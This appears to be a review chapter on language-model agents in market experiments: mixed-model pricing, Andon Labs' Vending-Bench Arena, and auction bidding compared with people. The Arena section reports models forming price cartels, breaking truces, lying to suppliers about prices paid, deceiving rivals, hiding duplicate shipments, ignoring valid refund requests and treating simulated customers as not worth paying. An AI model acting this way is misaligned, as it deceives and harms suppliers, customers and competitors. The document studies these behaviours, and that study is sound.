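The firms in these experiments mostly ran on the same model. Real competitors may buy models from different companies, and this variety might prevent tacit collusion, because a model should find it harder to predict a rival unlike itself. Lee tests this in four-firm markets with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. In the first markets all four firms use the same model, then two firms use one model and two use another, and finally each firm uses a different model. Each market had 20 runs of 200 rounds.

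| Market | Profit index | Average for the same models on their own | Higher profit | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | Claude | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | DeepSeek | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | DeepSeek | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | Gemini | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | Claude | 3 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −0.11 | 0.04 | DeepSeek | 2 |
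| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | Claude | 5 |

Mixing models did not generally prevent collusion. Across all runs, the index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most collusive market mixed Gemini and Claude, and its customers were no better off than under a monopoly.

Lee attributes the pattern to where prices start and where they stop. Every Gemini agent in every run opened at 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and every Claude agent opened at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped changing them. Gemini's prices started and settled highest, so markets that included Gemini tended to settle at high prices.

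The opening price can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek opened at 2.74 on average, above Claude, yet its own markets settled much lower. DeepSeek also cut its price after 63 percent of new undercuts in the first 30 rounds, compared with about half for Gemini and Claude, and it kept adjusting later. Lee changed the mix of models but did not impose different opening prices, so we can't separate the effect of the opening price from the effect of how each model adjusts afterward.

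In markets of Gemini and DeepSeek firms, Gemini kept the price up, but DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less. Gemini's average price was 1.85 and its profit index was 0.59, while DeepSeek's were 1.79 and 0.87. Lee compares this with price leadership, an older theory in which one firm holds the price up while others sell just below it. DeepSeek gained a lot from Gemini's presence, since its index was only 0.24 in markets where every firm was DeepSeek. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee writes that the same order holds in markets with one firm of each model, but there Claude's index of 0.16 was slightly higher than DeepSeek's 0.12.

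DeepSeek's notes used the phrase "price war" in 53 percent of rounds and Claude's in only 4 percent, although Claude's markets were far more collusive. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, text about price wars went with higher prices. DeepSeek may often have been describing price wars already under way, so counting the phrase is a poor way to compare how collusive different models are.

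In the market with one agent of each model, half of the runs ended near the Nash level, and customers kept 94 percent of what they gain from competition over monopoly. The variety of models could have brought the price down, but so could GPT-5 nano, which never settled on its own and unsettled nearly every market it joined. Lee ran no market with three different models and no GPT, so it isn't clear which was responsible. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the differences in the table between a mixed market and its parts is conclusive, except that the fully mixed market passes one of Lee's two tests.

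Other experiments also suggest that it matters how the agents differ. Lee cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who put GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash into a market based on the two-product one. Pairs from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) instead gave the agents different goals, telling one to maximise only its immediate profit. In a typical run, its patient rival settled at 1.65, well below the collusive benchmark of 1.80.

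Across all runs in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, unequal patience reduced the price from 22 percent above the competitive level to 10 percent above it, and unequal access to data reduced it to 7 percent above. Differences in model size did not break up collusion. An agent told to ignore the future is in effect told to undercut, and two such agents might well have charged even less. The fall to 10 percent therefore shows the effect of adding an impatient competitor, but not necessarily the effect of agents differing in patience.

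### How often people collude

In decades of Cournot experiments with people, the number of firms has mattered a great deal. *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) compared markets of two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. Its abstract reports that pairs colluded to some extent, while groups of three tended to produce the Nash quantity. Markets of four or five never colluded and typically produced the Nash quantity or more, with some coming close to the quantity at which price equals cost.

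Smaller groups generally colluded more in other experiments too. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites an experiment by Fonseca and colleagues (2018) in which, without communication, output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues (2014) found collusion more often in pairs than in groups of three, though the difference was not significant among the managers in their study.

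Experiments with people usually run for far fewer rounds than the 200 or 300 that language-model agents play, and the number of rounds can affect whether players collude. In an earlier study, competitive behaviour in the first 25 to 50 rounds slowly gave way to collusion. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth followed it with an experiment in which people played for 1,200 rounds. Pairs again moved from competition to collusion, but four-firm markets never became permanently collusive, and their average output stayed above the Nash quantity throughout.

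Some models keep prices high in larger groups than people do in Cournot experiments. The closest comparison is with Deshpande and Jacobson's five GPT-4 firms, which also set quantities. Their prices were 12 to 32 percent above the Nash level, while groups of five people are typically at or below it. The firms in Lee's four-firm markets set prices, which gives each firm a stronger reason to undercut, but Claude still captured 79 percent of the monopoly gain. Claude's prices settled within 10 to 15 rounds, while the human pairs took far longer to become collusive.

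This is not true of language models in general, since half of DeepSeek's own markets ended near the Nash level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also reports that adding more language-model sellers breaks up collusion, as adding human sellers does. None of these comparisons uses the same market for language models and people. Deshpande and Jacobson's firms differed in size and could invest, while Lee's agents set prices for differentiated products.

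In *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018), 40 people each competed against a program that was not a language model. After about 300 rounds, the median person had cut output almost to the fully collusive level, and stayed there until the end at round 600. The paper concludes that such pairs can harm society more than pairs of people do, but the right comparison is with people who play each other for hundreds of rounds, and they also drift towards collusion. The experiment does show that a person can learn to restrict output just by seeing how an algorithm responds. A language model that responded as consistently might have the same effect on a human competitor, but GPT-5 nano, whose choices never settle, probably would not.

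### Telling the explanations apart

A high price could come from agents punishing price cuts, from poor optimisation or from a shared starting guess. The last two can overlap, because a starting guess only lasts if agents stop searching too early. The three explanations still lead to different predictions about what happens when an experimenter interferes with the market.

| Test | Punishment | Poor optimisation | Shared starting guess |
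|---|---|---|---|
| Force one firm to cut its price | Rivals cut too, then return to the old price | No consistent reply | Little or no reply |
| Put the agent alone, or against a fixed rival | It finds a near-optimal price | It misses the best price | It stays near its guess |
| Impose a different opening price | The final price may change, but firms defend it | The final price depends on how the agent searches | The final price follows the opening price |
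| Hide rivals' past prices | High prices collapse | High prices can remain | High prices can remain |

The most direct test of punishment is to force one agent to cut its price and see whether its rivals retaliate. Calvano and colleagues' older learning programs did retaliate. For language models, the closest evidence in Lee's experiment comes from undercuts that happened during normal play. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude cut their prices after about half of new undercuts. After that they did so only 22 and 18 percent of the time, respectively, and DeepSeek could stay a few cents below Gemini for the rest of the game. A firm that lets a rival take its customers for 150 rounds is not punishing it, although early retaliation may have taught rivals not to cut much further. Some of the undercuts were also only a cent or two, which an agent might reasonably ignore.

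In 4 of 20 runs, all four Gemini firms opened at a price of 3.00 and never corrected this shared guess, though each earned less than half its Nash profit. By the market's demand formula, a firm that dropped to 2.00 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 14 times as much. In their notes, the agents wrongly described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave. A reader who trusted those notes would have concluded that the firms were operating as a cartel, when they had actually made a pricing mistake.

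A remembered dollar figure cannot explain GPT-4's results in the same way. Fish and colleagues multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, so no single price would have been suitable in all of them. But this scaling doesn't rule out a habit of adding a certain percentage to cost. Lee used one scale, with a cost of 1.00 and allowed prices from 0 to 5. Claude's opening price of 2.50 is the midpoint of that range, and changing the limits would show whether this is a coincidence.

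Cao and Hu (2026), in *Collusive Pricing Under LLM*, show in theory how a shared bias could support collusion when two sellers rely on the same model. Their analysis depends on how strongly the model leans towards recommending high prices, which changes as its developer retrains it, and on how consistently its answers follow that lean. Below a critical level of consistency, competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome. Settings that make the model's answers more reproducible can raise consistency past that level and lead to collusion. Lee's mixed markets suggest that sellers don't need to share a model to collude, because Gemini and Claude colluded more together than either did in single-model markets.

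Older pricing programs could also charge high prices because they optimised poorly. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reviews work by Asker and colleagues on Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each price earns. If two such programs update only the estimates for the prices they have just charged, their other estimates become outdated and they can get stuck at high prices. Updating every estimate each round prevents this. Language-model agents also see only what their chosen price earned, and language-model traders in larger markets fail to reach the competitive price even without collusion. A similar test would give the agents a table of what every other price would have earned in the last round. If prices fell as a result, that would suggest the agents had charged high prices out of ignorance, which would be a less likely explanation if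 prices stayed high.

The monopoly runs and the games against simple opponents are evidence against plain incompetence as the explanation for GPT-4's pricing, and the implanted sentences show that concern about price wars plays some part. No result yet shows that its rivals' responses were strong enough to make undercutting unprofitable. This would be easy to check with Fish and colleagues' restarts. An experimenter could restore a finished run, impose a large price cut on one firm and let the other respond for 20 rounds.

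Even a weak reply would not prove that the agents had made a mistake. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues question the common view that high prices require either threats or a failure to optimise. In their model, one seller commits to a learning algorithm, and the other then chooses the pricing rule that earns it the most against that algorithm. Prices can end up near the monopoly level even when the second seller is limited to rules that ignore what its rival does, and so cannot make threats.

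## Making and breaking agreements with rivals

An agent that can message its rivals can propose a price and promise to keep to it, rather than guess from their prices alone whether they will keep them high. It can also break its promise. Much of the evidence on how language models behave when they can make such agreements comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests how well AI agents run businesses. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. The Arena grew out of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which tests whether a single agent can manage a simple business coherently over a very long series of decisions.

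### A year at the same location

The Arena builds on the rules of the current single-agent test, which Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its machine. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets retail prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. One simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

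In the Arena, agents can email one another, trade goods and send money, and Andon Labs scores each agent separately. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a one-cent price difference can shift most of a product's sales.

The single-agent prompt tells the model to maximise its profits and bank balance, and says it will be "judged solely" on the balance at the end of the year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the Arena's goal as making more money than the other models. These goals give different reasons to join a cartel. An agreement that raises every balance by $1,000 helps an agent that wants a large balance, but it doesn't help an agent that only wants to finish first unless that agent cheats.

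The agents know that their rivals are also AI systems. Human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. An agent can report a rival to the management, but in the July 2026 round every report got the same automatic reply, saying the report "may or may not be acted upon". TechRepublic writes that no intervention followed.

### A price floor of $2.15

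The July round put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The business magazine Inc. Russia describes how the round's first cartel collapsed. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when a bottle cost $1.50 wholesale, and argued that everyone would profit. As soon as its rivals agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus also charged $2.14. Sol then asked the management to intervene, fine Opus or disqualify it, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

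Such an agreement is fragile, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day, always from the cheapest of three machines, and split equally between them when prices are the same.

| Prices | Cheater's profit per day | Profit per day of each other seller |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| One charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $19.20 | $0 |
| All charge $2.14 | $6.40 | $6.40 |
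| All charge $1.55 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

One day of cheating earns the cheater an extra $12.70. If its rivals match the new price, it then earns 10 cents a day less than it would have under the agreement, so losing the gain takes 127 days. If they drop to $1.55 instead, the gain is gone in just over two days. Opus's reply of $2.14 was a sensible way to win back customers, but it was almost worthless as a punishment, and either of them could still undercut the other at $2.13.

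The order of events suggests that Sol proposed the floor in order to undercut it. But Sol may have intended to keep to it and then noticed how much a one-cent cut would earn. Only its reasoning from before the proposal could help tell which happened, and even that may not show what caused the decision.

### Truces, refunds and wholesale terms

Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's account of Andon Labs' results. Opus also proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, a figure that Andon Labs repeats in its later post, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). According to Inc. Russia, Opus tried to divide the market by product category and agreed on minimum prices while planning to undercut them on the most profitable items.

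Comparing how reliably models keep truces requires knowing how many each model made as well as how many it broke. A model that makes 30 truces and breaks 11 is more reliable than one that makes two and breaks both. Neither TechRepublic nor Inc. Russia gives the number that each model made. Opus may have broken more agreements partly because it sought more of them.

Opus also found a way to make a promise costly to break. It began selling stock wholesale to its rivals, offering discounts only to those that kept their retail prices where Opus wanted them and threatening a price war against any that refused. If a rival that sells 10 bottles a day pays its own supplier $1.50 a bottle, and Opus offers the same bottle for $1.30, the rival saves $2 a day until it undercuts the agreed price. Losing that saving would not outweigh the one-day gain of $12.70 in the example above, but it is a much larger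 penalty than the 10 cents a day that follows from a matched price. It also continues without anyone having to start a price war.

The models also treated customers differently. Opus paid $8.54 in refunds across its six games, while Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus saw no clear penalty for ignoring refund requests and reasoned that doing so would save money and tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Inc. Russia adds that Opus never lied to customers directly but left valid requests unanswered.

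TechFeed reports that Opus still finished the round second, with about $7,000, behind Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi with about $3,200. If both refund totals cover all six games, Opus saved about $108 a game on refunds compared with Sol, which is small next to a balance of $7,000. TechRepublic says that Opus set a record of $11,182 in a year of competition, but Andon Labs lists $11,181.87 as Opus's average when it ran a machine with no rivals.

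### Lying to suppliers

An agent that buys more cheaply than its rivals can undercut them and still make a profit, and several models have lied to get lower prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its visible text at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices.

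In at least two runs of the September 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, told suppliers it had been paying less than it really had. In one run, it paid its supplier $1.35 for a soda and asked for a discount to $1.00, which the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. It also claimed to have done business with that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.

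Both of these runs had only one agent, so this kind of deception does not require rivalry. The pressure to earn money seems to be enough. A model that lies to suppliers when it is alone may lie more often when a rival is undercutting it, but testing this would require counting lies per negotiation in both settings.

Some agents deceived their rivals. Claude Opus 4.6 steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The model also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock. Grok 4.7, a September 2026 model from xAI, lied to suppliers and rivals, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

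### How successive models behaved

The Arena has run several times during 2026 with new models, so its results are a rough record of how behaviour changed between versions.

| Round | Models | Price agreements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals | Opus 4.6 beat its rivals |
| May | Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models | Opus 4.8 finished behind both |
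| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did | Fable 5 finished last |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 joined or proposed cartels in all six games | Sol reportedly first |
| September | GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 | None | GPT-6 Sol won three of four games |

The website Claude World reports that in February, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that set prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without such tactics, according to *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026). The article's source is Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes GPT-5.5, but Andon Labs also found that the prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were real.

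Andon Labs found less price-fixing in Opus 4.8, released in May, than in the three previous Claude models it tested, and no instance of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had seen in them. The model still joined cartels knowingly. In one game it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed price coordination, agreed to the proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. In its reasoning it called this "tacit" coordination, but it then made the agreement by message, so the collusion was explicit.

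Opus 4.8 was also much worse at running the business. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept its Coke price well above its competitors' even after sales stopped. Some of its better conduct could therefore reflect a lack of skill, since an agent that struggles to stock its own machine has little surplus to sell to a rival with conditions attached. Lack of skill better explains why Opus 4.8 didn't use supplies to pressure rivals than why it didn't lie, because inventing a quote doesn't require skill at running a shop.

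In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a partial return to the earlier behaviour. Across five Arena games, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start a price agreement. It planned to turn one competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could control. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement and passing it off as "market stabilization".

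Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 games and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 10 percent of the time. Part of the difference comes from Fable 5 sending roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Volume does not explain all of it, because the share of Fable 5's emails that tried to coordinate was also more than twice as high.

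The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is much harder to attribute to chance. Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 in none of its four, a split that would occur about once in 210 times if both had the same tendency to collude. Opus 5.5 had different opponents, which may have been less willing to collude, but that was not the only reason, because it considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. It still lied to suppliers and refused refunds, which suggests that a model that won't collude with rivals will not necessarily treat suppliers and customers honestly.

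OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude in June, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a cartel in July. GPT-6 Sol did not collude in September, but it was the first GPT model Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods a supplier had never charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. A newer model from the same company may be better in one respect and worse in another, so "Claude models collude" and "GPT models compete fairly" are both poor summaries.

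GPT-5.5 turned down every offer to collude in June and still finished ahead of Fable 5, which made the offers. A cartel that held prices up for everyone could explain this, because a seller outside it can charge slightly less and take the customers, much as DeepSeek's model did beside Gemini in Lee's market. But Fable 5 may also have been worse at running a business, since it trailed Opus 4.7 when it ran a machine alone.

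### Whether the games predict real conduct

These results come from a handful of games, and finding one good supplier early can affect a whole simulated year. Backlund and Petersson found high variance between runs in the original test. In the current single-agent test, Andon Labs reports Opus 5's average with a margin of plus or minus $2,094. If balances in the Arena vary nearly as much, Sol's lead of about $400 in July is weak evidence of which model was better. The number of cartels is less sensitive to such luck, but agents in the same game influence one another, so three colluding agents in one game are closer to one observation than to three.

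The results also have little independent confirmation. Andon Labs designs the games, runs them and selects the passages of reasoning that it publishes. The research organisation Epoch AI lists scores on its *Vending-Bench 2* page, but it takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard and does not rerun the test.

The prompt gives the agent no reason to care about anything except money, and the management never punishes anyone, so ignoring a refund request is profitable and a cartel carries no legal risk. The Arena therefore shows what some models will do when misconduct is profitable, but not how many would do the same if an employer objected or a regulator could impose fines. In one case Opus 4.8 declined to collude, reasoning that collusion was "probably against the rules", which suggests that punishment would matter to it. Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often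 gave ethical reasons for the same choice. A model that behaves well from fear of punishment should behave worse wherever it believes that nobody is checking. However, both kinds of reason come from reasoning traces and may not be why the model made its choice.

Andon Labs found that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to make it. Andon Labs guesses that the model avoids what is easy to detect, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. The evidence for this guess is thin. Proposing to fix prices by email leaves a written record with a rival who might report it, so a model that cared mainly about detection should have avoided that too. Training that dealt more often with fraud than with cartels would produce the same pattern.

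Many of the agents also recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only simulated. If a model lies only because it believes that no customer exists, its lies in the Arena are weak evidence of how it would behave in a real shop. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, accepts that the setting is artificial but is still concerned. According to Inc. Russia, he says that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models do. He warns that a model could mistake a real business for a test.

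More realistic tests might reduce the problem. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes AI-run cafes, stores and radio stations whose operating records can become repeatable tests. A model should find it harder to recognise a test built from a real shop's correspondence, but those records cannot show how competitors would have answered a message the shop never sent.

### People who can talk to their rivals

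No group of people has played the Arena, so the nearest human benchmark comes from laboratory markets in which sellers could chat. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), people set prices in markets of two, four, six and eight firms, with and without the chance to talk. The seller with the lowest price served the customers, so undercutting was as tempting as it is in the Arena. Talking raised profits in markets of every size. It raised them most in medium-sized markets, because pairs often colluded without talking, while large groups struggled to keep agreements even when they could talk.

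Groups of four people rarely collude when they can't exchange messages, which is why Claude's high prices in Lee's silent four-firm market stood out. When people can exchange messages, however, groups of that size gain the most from colluding. The cartel of four that Opus 4.6 organised in February is therefore roughly what one would expect if four people had run the machines. The four September games without any cartel are less like what people would do.

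People's agreements also seem to have lasted better than the July truces. Fonseca and Normann found that groups kept colluding after the experimenters switched off the chat, which people had used to settle disputes as well as to agree on prices. After Sol undercut the $2.15 floor, Opus matched the cut and Sol went to the management, and the accounts mention no attempt to restore the floor. In May, Opus 4.8 behaved more like the human subjects. It asked a rival to return to the agreed prices, promised to hold its own prices steady and warned that the rival would be the first to lose in a price war.

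Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, studied which messages make people keep an agreement. Their subjects played a game in which cheating could be punished later, so colluding made sense only if both players expected that punishment. Credible threats to punish were the most effective messages, though promises to collude also helped. By that standard, Opus 4.8 was sending the right kind of message, while Sol's argument that everyone would profit from the floor lacked the threat that works best on people. Whether threats also work best on language models is an open question. The Arena's emails could help answer it if someone sorted the agreements by the messages that came before them and checked how long each one lasted.

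How often people cheat depends on such details, so no single human rate can be compared with Opus 5's 11 broken truces. A fair comparison would require both experiments to have similar numbers of agreements and sellers, and a similar gain from breaking an agreement.

In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012) let people form cartels that an authority could detect and fine. Fines reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed, because people used the fines to punish partners who cheated. Some subjects reported a cartel after a partner cheated, even though they had to pay a fine themselves, and the threat of a report helped to discourage cheating in the remaining cartels. Leniency for the member who reported deterred more cartels, and rewards for reporting brought prices down to the competitive level.

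Sol's complaint about Opus resembles those reports, except that Sol itself had cheated and the complaint brought it no penalty. If the management had fined every member of a reported cartel, it would have fined Sol too. Andon Labs could test the effect of fines by running the same models in some games where the management fines cartels and others where it ignores them. In the human experiment, fines affected prices differently from the number of cartels, so the test would have to record both.

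## Bidding for prizes and dividing limited resources

Sellers who compete on price can all earn more by not undercutting each other, but in an auction only one bidder gets the item, and each bids without knowing how much the others want it. Economists have worked out the best bids for the standard auctions and have watched people bid in them for decades, so auctions allow an unusually precise comparison between models and people.

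### Three ways to sell one item

Suppose three bidders want an item. Each knows only their own value for it, which is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $49. One of them values it at $30.

In a first-price auction, everyone submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Bidding $30 would earn nothing even if it won, so the bidder should offer less and accept a lower chance of winning. If both rivals bid two thirds of their values, a bid of b beats them when both their values are below 1.5b, so the expected profit is

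(30 − b) × (1.5b / 49)²

Suppose a bidder values the prize at $30 and two rivals each bid two thirds of their own values. The bidder's expected profit is about $3.16 at a bid of $15, $3.75 at $20 and $2.93 at $25. The best bid is $20, which is also two thirds of the bidder's value, so bidding two thirds of one's value is a Nash equilibrium. With n bidders, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n of the value.

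In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the prize at $30 should bid $30. Bidding $35 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $30 and $35. If that bid is $33, the bidder wins but pays $3 more than the prize is worth to them. Bidding $25 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $25 and $30. If that bid is $27, the bidder misses a $3 profit. Bidding one's value is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do.

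In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in small steps, and each bidder chooses at every step whether to stay or leave. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. If a bidder values the prize at $30 and the rivals leave at $18 and $24, that bidder wins and pays $24. People do not do equally well in this format and in a second-price sealed-bid auction, although someone who understands one should do equally well in the other, since *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) points out that both use the same rule to decide who wins and what they pay.

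### Errors of similar size in different directions

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, with results updated in September 2026) compared five models with people in seven auction formats. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash answer without extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini reasons at length before each decision, and Llama 3 8B is a small open model. Three copies of the same model bid against each other in a single auction, each told to maximise its expected profit. In each sealed-bid format with private values, GPT-4o made 270 to 291 usable bids and every other model made about 90.

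The table gives the average gap between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. "Partly shared" values combine a component common to all bidders with a private one. Bidders can see when others leave in the open clock but not in the closed clock. A dash means the model made eight or fewer usable bids.

| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
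|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
| Second-price, partly shared values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Closed clock, partly shared values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
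| Open clock, partly shared values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

The human figures are estimates, because published experiments rarely include individual bids. Shah and colleagues reconstructed likely bids from reported averages and frequencies, and they use the results only to compare directions and rankings.

In second-price auctions with private values, people mostly bid too much. In the human experiment, 67 percent of bids were above value, 27 percent at value and 6 percent below. Most language models erred by bidding too little. Among bids more than 2 percent away from value, 81 percent of GPT-4o's, 94 percent of Llama's and all of Gemini's were too low. About two thirds of Claude's errors were too high, but it also mostly underbid when values were partly shared. GPT-5-mini made only one error in 87 bids. In first-price auctions, people and the three large non-reasoning models mostly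 bid above the equilibrium.

An older experiment in *How much do you bid?* (Tsuchihashi, 2023) found the same split, with ChatGPT bidding too much in first-price auctions and slightly too little in second-price ones.

Always bidding 90 percent of value could produce both errors, since that is 10 percent too little in a second-price auction and, with three bidders, 35 percent too much in a first-price auction. GPT-4o came fairly close to doing this. Its error rates imply that its bids averaged at least 91 percent of value in the second-price auction and at most 85 percent in the first-price one. It did bid less in the first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, but it lowered its bids by much less than it should have.

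The human first-price figure is nearly the same size, but it comes from auctions with five bidders, where the equilibrium bid is four fifths of value. The reconstructed human bids are almost equal to value. Bidding that way leaves people next to no profit, while GPT-4o's bids left it a profit of at least 15 percent of its value on average.

### Whether the same auctions are hard for both

Shah and colleagues' main finding compares which auction formats are hardest for models and for humans. Among the five formats without a common value, the order of difficulty for GPT-4o matches the human order in eight of ten pairs. For Claude and Gemini, which have enough data for four formats each, five of six pairs match. For Llama, the order is the reverse of the human one. GPT-5-mini makes too few errors for its ranking to mean much. In the clock auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy outright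 and never completed the step-by-step procedure.

Shah and colleagues recommend using such models to screen auction designs before testing them on people, but not to predict the size or direction of people's mistakes. The evidence for this use is suggestive but thin. A random ranking of five formats would agree with the human ranking on at least eight of the ten pairs about 12 percent of the time. The clearest shared result, that first-price auctions are harder than second-price ones, would also appear for the bidder that always offers 90 percent of its value, even though that bidder ignores the rules and so has no more difficulty with one format than the other.

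The clock's advantage is more informative because the best strategy is the same with and without it. People's error fell from 9.3 percent with sealed bids to 3.5 percent with the open clock, and GPT-4o's fell from 10.7 to 0.8 percent. With a clock, bidders only have to notice whether the price has passed their value for the item, which seems to be easier for both people and GPT-4o than turning that value into a bid.

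People also bid more truthfully when a sealed bid is merely described as the price at which they would leave a clock auction. This description reduced GPT-4o's error from 11.8 to 6.2 percent and Claude's from 8.1 to 7.1 percent, but raised Gemini's from 5.0 to 9.3 percent. Shah and colleagues say that Gemini had little error left to remove, which explains why the description might not help, but not why it nearly doubled the error.

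They also simulated eBay-style online auctions with a deadline. People on eBay often bid at the last moment so that rivals have no time to respond. They did so less on Amazon's early auction site, where a late bid extended the deadline. In the simulations, the winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed deadline, but in only 2 of 30 with automatic extensions. The model evidently responded to the closing rule, although its training data may also have included descriptions of last-minute bidding on eBay.

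In another experiment, reported in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), people and models acted as sellers and chose a reserve price, below which the item would not be sold. The 40 people made this choice over 60 rounds, and the models went through the same process. People set higher reserve prices than the models, averaging 27.3, and some chose the extremes of the allowed range, while no model went above 80. The models' more cautious prices led to more sales and slightly higher total earnings, because a high reserve price raises revenue only when exactly one bidder is willing to meet it.

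### When winning is bad news

In the auctions so far, bidders knew what the item was worth to them. In a common-value auction, such as one for drilling rights, the item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. Suppose it is worth $25 and three bidders estimate its value at $12, $27 and $40. If each bids its estimate, the third wins. It loses $15 in a first-price auction and $2 in a second-price one. The winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the value the most, a problem called the winner's curse.

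More bidders make the curse worse. If estimates can be off by up to $20 in either direction, the highest of n estimates is on average too high by

20 × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

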